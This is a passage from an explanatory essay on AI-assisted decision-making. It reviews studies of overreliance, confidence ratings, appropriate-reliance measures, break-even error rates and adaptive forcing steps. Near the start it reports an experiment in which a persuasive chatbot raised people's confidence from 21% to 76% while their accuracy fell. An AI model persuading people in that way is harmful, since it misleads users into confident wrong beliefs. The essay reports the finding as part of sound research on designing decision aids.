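Many questionnaires ask people how confident they are in their decisions. Eight of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected confidence ratings, which were among the most common ratings. Confidence is a poor substitute for accuracy when the AI is persuasive. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people's average confidence on the last question rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% afterwards, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

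Earlier research supports this. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people who were more confident in their performance did worse. They also cite an experiment in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid its bias. The 2021 paper cites education research in which students thought they had learned more from easy, passive lessons but did better on tests after more demanding, active ones.

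Despite these results, self-assessment may sometimes be useful. In the few studies of ordinary software that Hornbæk and Law could analyse, people's judgements of their own accuracy ranged from fairly good to worse than useless. People can probably judge themselves better when a mistake has a visible result, such as an error message.

### People misjudge why they prefer something

People may also be wrong about the reasons for their preferences. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of invented work emails and asked which they would rather have an AI help them answer. The 16 emails varied in urgency, the effort needed to reply, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine. After making 15 choices, each person ranked these four factors by importance.

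Effort was the only factor that significantly predicted which emails people chose, with a correlation of 0.60. The correlation for urgency was about zero, yet people ranked urgency as the most important factor. The researchers overstate the result when they call this a complete inversion, because people ranked effort a close second, with an average rank of 2.18 compared with 2.06 for urgency. The urgency correlation is also imprecise because there were only 16 emails. By a rough calculation, the true figure could be as high as 0.5.

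The researchers also used the factors to predict people's choices. Weights based on the rankings predicted 57.7% of choices correctly, equal weights 58.9%, and weights based on the choices 61.3%. The last method had an advantage because its weights came from the same choices it predicted. The ranking-based weights were 40% for urgency and 30% for effort, a bigger difference than the nearly tied rankings justify.

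People mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave straight after a choice and in 66% of their reflections at the end. The reflections were longer and covered an average of 2.8 themes, compared with about one in the immediate reasons. This difference can explain most of the increase without a large distortion of memory. As a share of all themes, urgency rose only from about 20% to 24%, while effort fell from about 14% to 11%.

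The study therefore gives modest evidence that people misjudge what drives their preferences. This is mainly a reason to be careful about building a product around users' accounts of what features they want or why they liked a design. The study did not measure whether the AI's help improved anyone's emails, and it does not suggest that people are wrong about which option they prefer.

### Ratings during a task and afterwards

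An overall impression can replace people's memory of how a task went. In the 2000 hypertext experiment by Raghavan and Perlman, people looked for answers in four ways. They used web pages with automatically generated links, a web search, printed documents with cross-references, and printed documents with an index. They rated their confidence in each answer as they went, then rated each method at the end. Higher ratings are better:

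| | Linked web pages | Web search | Cross-referenced paper | Indexed paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in seconds | 83 | 107 | 121 | 105 |
| Right answers | 77% | 78% | 76% | 77% |
| Confidence during the task | 9.1 | 8.9 | 8.3 | 8.9 |
| Accuracy, rated afterwards | 8.8 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Speed, rated afterwards | 8.2 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

Web search and indexed paper took almost the same time, but people afterwards rated web search as much faster. They also thought they had been more accurate on the web, although accuracy hardly differed. The speed ratings put the four methods in exactly the order the designers had predicted by intuition, so with no other data the designers would have concluded that they were right.

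Confidence ratings given during the task were more useful, because people were significantly more confident in correct answers. But these ratings differed from the others in scope as well as timing, since each covered a single answer rather than a whole method. The published statistics also imply that only 16 people took part.

Asking earlier does not help if people can't see the error. The students who talked to a persuasive chatbot rated their confidence right after each conversation and were still far too confident. In the fat experiment, people rated their trust after every four plates and the AI's helpfulness after every 12, and both ratings were higher with the ingredient lists.

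### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could test these explanations by comparing the same two designs under different conditions:

| Possible cause of the gap | What to change | Expected result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| People don't learn about errors | Reveal the right answers before the questionnaire | The gap shrinks |
| Errors are too rare to matter to users | Make the AI wrong more often, and reveal the answers | The gap shrinks |
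| People dislike the extra time | Add the same wait to the easy design, after the decision | The gap shrinks |
| Trust questions overlap with reliance | Ask separately about trust, willingness to use and number of errors | The gap appears mainly in trust |
| People remember the task badly | Ask after each decision and again at the end | The gap is larger at the end |

The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues came close to the first test, because ratings of the two assistants differed only after shoppers learned the outcome. But the assistants differed in their training, not their interface. Jones and colleagues randomly varied both feedback and whether people had a conversation or saw a hint. They report the difference in likeability only for all participants combined, so it is unclear whether feedback made the conversations less popular.

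Feedback may not always favour the more careful design. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports two meal experiments in which people gave an AI's advice more weight once they could see the outcomes. Explaining how the model worked had a smaller and less consistent effect. In both experiments, the AI was right 75% of the time, while people working alone were right less than half the time. Feedback would have shown people that the AI made mistakes, but fewer than they did, so they might have had even less patience for a step that delayed its advice.

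## Choosing a design when ratings and decisions disagree

When one version of an aid helps people catch more mistakes and another gets better ratings, a designer has to decide how much each advantage is worth. An overall accuracy score and a satisfaction survey don't contain enough information for that. For each version, the designer should record:

- accuracy when the AI is right and, separately, accuracy when it is wrong
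- how often people reject right advice and how often they accept wrong advice
- the time each decision takes
- ratings, with separate questions about trust, effort and willingness to use the aid
- how many people still use the aid after several weeks, if they are free to stop

A designer who measured only overreliance would favour any version that makes people distrust the AI, even one that leads them to ignore it. Continued use is the hardest item to measure, because measuring it takes weeks and requires a working product. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have seldom studied how reliance develops over time.

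### Measuring appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues introduced a pair of measures in 2023 that nearly half of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis have since used. The measures compare first and final answers in cases where only the person or only the AI starts out right:

relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one / cases where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right

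relative self-reliance = right answers kept despite wrong advice / cases where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong

Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% for relative AI reliance and 0% for relative self-reliance, and someone who ignores it scores the reverse. Perfectly appropriate reliance would score 100% on both.

Here is an invented example with 100 yes-or-no cases. People start out right on 70 of them, and the AI is right on 80.

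| Starting point | Cases | Right at the end, simple design | Right at the end, demanding design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Person wrong, AI right | 24 | 18 | 16 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 14 | 7 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| All cases | 100 | 81 | 82 |

With the simple design, relative AI reliance is 18 out of 24, or 75%, and relative self-reliance is 7 out of 14, or 50%. With the demanding design, the figures are 67% and 71%. People are better at resisting wrong advice with the demanding design, but slightly worse at accepting right advice.

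These measures require asking people for a first answer, which is itself a forcing step, so a designer should also test each version without that step and compare the results with those of a group that has no AI. The measures also use few cases. In the example, only 14 of the 100 cases count towards relative self-reliance, so a person who answers a dozen questions might provide one or two. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing groups than for judging individuals.

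### The break-even error rate

In the 2020 meal study by Buçinca and colleagues, people who saw example plates were 15 percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong than people who saw ingredient lists, and 3 points less accurate when it was right. If e is the AI's error rate, switching from lists to example plates changes overall accuracy by

15e − 3(1 − e) = 18e − 3 points.

This is zero when e is one sixth, so example plates lead to more correct decisions only if the AI is wrong in more than one case in six. The AI in the experiment was wrong in one case in four, which gives example plates an advantage of 1.5 points. If the AI were wrong in one case in ten, they would have a disadvantage of 1.2 points.

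The 3-point loss, however, was not statistically significant. If there were no loss, example plates would be better at any error rate. A rough calculation from the published test result puts the true difference between a loss of about 9 points and a gain of about 3. With a 9-point loss, the break-even error rate would be more than a third. The 15-point gain is also uncertain, so one in six is a starting estimate that a designer would need to check with a larger test.

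The calculation matters more as AI systems improve, because a design that helps people catch errors has fewer errors to catch, while any loss of accuracy on correct advice applies to almost every case. If the AI were wrong 2% of the time, example plates would prevent 3 mistakes per 1,000 decisions and cause 29. The real balance could be worse, because people might check a rarely wrong AI less often, and its remaining errors might be harder to spot. An experiment in which 25% of the advice is wrong is therefore a poor guide to how a design would perform with an AI that is wrong 2% of the time.

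So far, both kinds of mistake have counted equally. If accepting wrong advice does k times as much harm as rejecting right advice, example plates are better when

15ke > 3(1 − e), or e > 1 / (1 + 5k).

| Harm from accepting wrong advice, compared with rejecting right advice | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| Half as bad | 28.6% |
| Equally bad | 16.7% |
| Twice as bad | 9.1% |
| 5 times as bad | 3.8% |
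| 10 times as bad | 2.0% |

*Adjust for Trust* gives the example of a company that makes an aid for clinicians and worries more about overreliance than underreliance, because it might be liable for the results. But a doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis can hurt a patient as badly as one who accepts a wrong diagnosis, so the value of k should be based on the consequences for the people affected rather than the company's liability.

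### Why a designer should still care about ratings

A design can't help people who stop using it. In the discussion of their 2021 ingredient experiment, Buçinca and colleagues warn that fewer people may adopt systems with forcing steps. They did not measure adoption, so the following figures are invented. Suppose people make the right decision 65% of the time without an aid. The benefit across everyone who could use it is

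share who use the aid × (accuracy with the aid − accuracy without it).

| | Simple design | Demanding design |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the aid | 74% | 77% |
| Gain for each user | 9 points | 12 points |
| Share who use it | 80% | 50% |
| Gain across everyone | 7.2 points | 6.0 points |

The demanding design is better for each person who uses it but worse overall. It would be better overall only if more than 60% of people used it.

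The people who give up on a demanding design may be the ones it would have helped most. *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of how designers respond to obstacles built into AI tools, describes one participant who copied the AI's output word for word when there were no obstacles and rejected the obstacles when there were. If such people leave, a trial in which everyone has to use the tool will overstate how much it helps those who stay. But if an aid makes decisions worse on the whole, low adoption is a good thing, which can favour the less popular design.

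People's time also matters. In the experiment on graduate admissions, discussing an application with the AI took about 200 seconds longer than reading an ordinary recommendation, and people made 8 more right decisions per 100. That is roughly 40 minutes of extra work for each additional right decision. This may be worth it for a university place, but few people would spend that long to get a minor decision right, such as what to have for lunch.

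Then there is the experience of the work itself. In 1973, the economist Herbert Simon asked whether organisations should deliberately give up some efficiency to make work rewarding and enjoyable. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, tested how people would make that choice. Their 800 participants played managers who assigned projects either to a person or to an AI. They knew how accurate each was likely to be and how much the person would enjoy the project compared with their other work. The researchers modelled the choices as

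P(assign to the person) = σ(a + b × accuracy difference + c × enjoyment),

where σ again turns a number into a probability. Dividing b by c gives the number of enjoyment points needed to make up for one point of accuracy.

In the first experiment, with 200 people, this exchange rate was about 3.5. In the second, with 600 people, it was 2.96 for low-stakes projects, 4.03 for medium-stakes ones and 6.11 for high-stakes ones. People therefore gave up some accuracy for a worker's enjoyment at all three levels of stakes, but less readily when the stakes were higher. In the first experiment, they gave more weight to sparing someone unpleasant work than to giving them pleasant work.

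If those rates applied to decision aids, a step that reduced enjoyment by 10 points would have to raise accuracy by more than 3.4 points in a low-stakes task to be worthwhile, and by more than 1.6 points in a high-stakes one. However, Collins and colleagues studied the allocation of whole tasks, and their participants neither used an aid nor did the work. The figures are better evidence that people consider enjoyment a legitimate goal than evidence of how much accuracy an interface should give up for it.

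The choice of design also depends on who is harmed by a mistake. Someone choosing their own television can reasonably accept a slightly worse choice if the design makes choosing easier. A loan officer's enjoyment of a design is a much weaker reason to use it if it leads the officer to turn down more applicants who would have repaid.

### Using a demanding design only where it is likely to help

Unless the company will also change how it trains the model, the most promising way to ease the conflict between ratings and decisions is to use the demanding design only where it is likely to help, as Buçinca and colleagues proposed for forcing steps.

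The break-even error rate can serve as the threshold for showing example plates. Suppose the meal AI is wrong on 10 plates in 100, and the system can flag 20 plates as doubtful, including 7 of the 10 errors. The error rate among the flagged plates is 35%, well above the break-even rate of one in six. Showing example plates only for those 20 would add 7 × 0.15 − 13 × 0.03, or about 0.7 right decisions per 100, while showing them for every plate would lose 1.2. Users would still see the ingredient lists they preferred for the other 80 plates.

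The gain is modest, and it depends on people responding to example plates as they did in the experiment. In a real product, users might learn that example plates mean the AI is unsure. That could make them more careful with the flagged plates and less careful with the three errors the system missed.

*Adjust for Trust* used the person's trust as the signal instead. People answered a series of questions, learned the right answer after each one and rated their trust in the AI out of 10. The doctors in the study accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. In an experiment with science questions, some people had to wait 10 seconds before making a final decision whenever their trust was above 8. They accepted less wrong advice than people who never had to wait.

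No group had to wait on every question, so this result doesn't show whether a selective pause works as well as a constant one. The researchers did compare selective and constant counter-explanations, which gave reasons why the AI might be wrong, and found them more useful when they appeared only at moments of high trust. With an overconfident AI, people who saw them every time did worse at those moments than people who never saw them, perhaps because they had stopped reading them closely.

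The main obstacle is finding out how much someone trusts the AI, because asking after every question is itself an interruption. The researchers tried five ways of estimating trust from the interaction, and the best had a correlation of only 0.51 with what people reported. They also point out that high trust may be justified if the AI is much more accurate than the user. They judged the pauses by reliance and accuracy, so it is unclear whether selective pauses bothered people less than constant ones would have.

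How a person handled the AI's earlier mistakes may be a more practical signal of overreliance than a personality questionnaire. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that each person's rate of overreliance stayed stable throughout the study but was only marginally related to personality traits, including need for cognition. To use this signal, a system would need some cases where the right answer eventually becomes known, or a few test cases with deliberately wrong advice.

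### Learning which kind of help to give

A designer can estimate the rule from data instead of choosing it by hand. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), people chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. For each question, the system could give no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.

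The researchers first gave 142 people a mix of different kinds of help and recorded how they did. They sorted the results into 64 situations by the question's topic, the person's need for cognition, two measures of their knowledge, and whether the AI was right. A learning algorithm then estimated the value of each kind of help in each situation. When the goal was accuracy, the algorithm ignored any effect on later questions, so it essentially picked the kind of help that had led to the most right answers in the same situation.

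They tested the resulting policy on 316 people and then on another 964. In both experiments, people made significantly more correct decisions with it than when they always got a recommendation and explanation, whether their need for cognition was high or low. In the larger experiment, it also beat explanations alone and randomly chosen help. Some groups did better than the AI alone. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition were right 75% of the time, compared with 71% for the AI and 59% for people working alone.

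The accuracy policy did not lower ratings. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition trusted it significantly more than constant recommendations. In the second, the only significant difference in ratings was that these people felt they had learned more with the accuracy policy. Neither experiment found a trade-off between enjoying the task and learning from it.

This is the best possible case, however, because the researchers gave the policy information about whether the AI was right, and it mostly withheld the advice when the AI was wrong. A real system with that information could recommend the other set of exercises instead. Without it, the system would have to estimate the chance of an error, and would sometimes hide good advice or show bad advice. The ratings might also fall if people noticed that the system kept withholding help they wanted.

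The same design can also work differently for different people. When they had to press a button to get advice, people with a low need for cognition asked for it only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for people with a high need for cognition. For many people in the first group, offering advice on request was nearly the same as offering none.

### When more thinking is not enough

A forcing step makes sense if people accept wrong advice because they aren't thinking. Jessica argues that the harder problems arise when people do think but start from mistaken beliefs or intuitions, and that better solutions might guide their reasoning without trying to stop every quick reaction.

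The larger of the two exercise experiments supports this argument. People with a low need for cognition learned more when they saw only explanations than when they also saw recommendations, which suggests that they were engaging with the material. But they also accepted more wrong advice. The explanations for wrong advice were true but irrelevant. For example, one might mention that running is intense when the person wanted to become more flexible. People may have thought about these explanations and found them convincing. If so, another pause probably wouldn't help, but a reminder of the person's main goal might.

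### Ending the extra step once it has done its job

A fixed delay makes people wait just as long whether or not they have already thought about the problem. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tested a restriction that ended once people had done some thinking of their own. Their 398 participants each wrote a short essay about the four-day working week. In one group, the assistant would discuss the topic and ask questions, but would write text on request only after the draft contained a position and an argument for it. Everyone then worked without help to judge eight AI-written passages, four of which contained an error.

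An asterisk marks a significant difference:

| | Ordinary chatbot | Writing help unlocked by engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Effort, out of 7 | 4.47 | 5.15* |
| Disruption to writing, out of 7 | 3.09 | 3.17 |
| Minutes spent writing | 23.3 | 28.0* |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 22.2 | 17.4* |
| Errors found and correctly classified | 38% | 44% |

People noticed the extra effort but did not find the assistant significantly more disruptive, and the total time was almost the same. They were also not significantly less satisfied, though that question was about their essay, not the assistant. This is evidence that a design can demand more effort without lowering its ratings. It is weaker evidence that the design improves judgement, because people were not significantly better at finding errors. They judged the passages faster with similar accuracy, perhaps because they knew the material better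 by then.

*Drag or Traction* suggests reducing the obstacles as people tire, after one participant stopped coping with them in the final part of the study. That would make a long session more bearable, but tired people may also be the most likely to accept a wrong answer without checking it. A designer could instead keep the demanding steps for the few decisions where a mistake would do the most harm, so that people still have energy for them late in the day.
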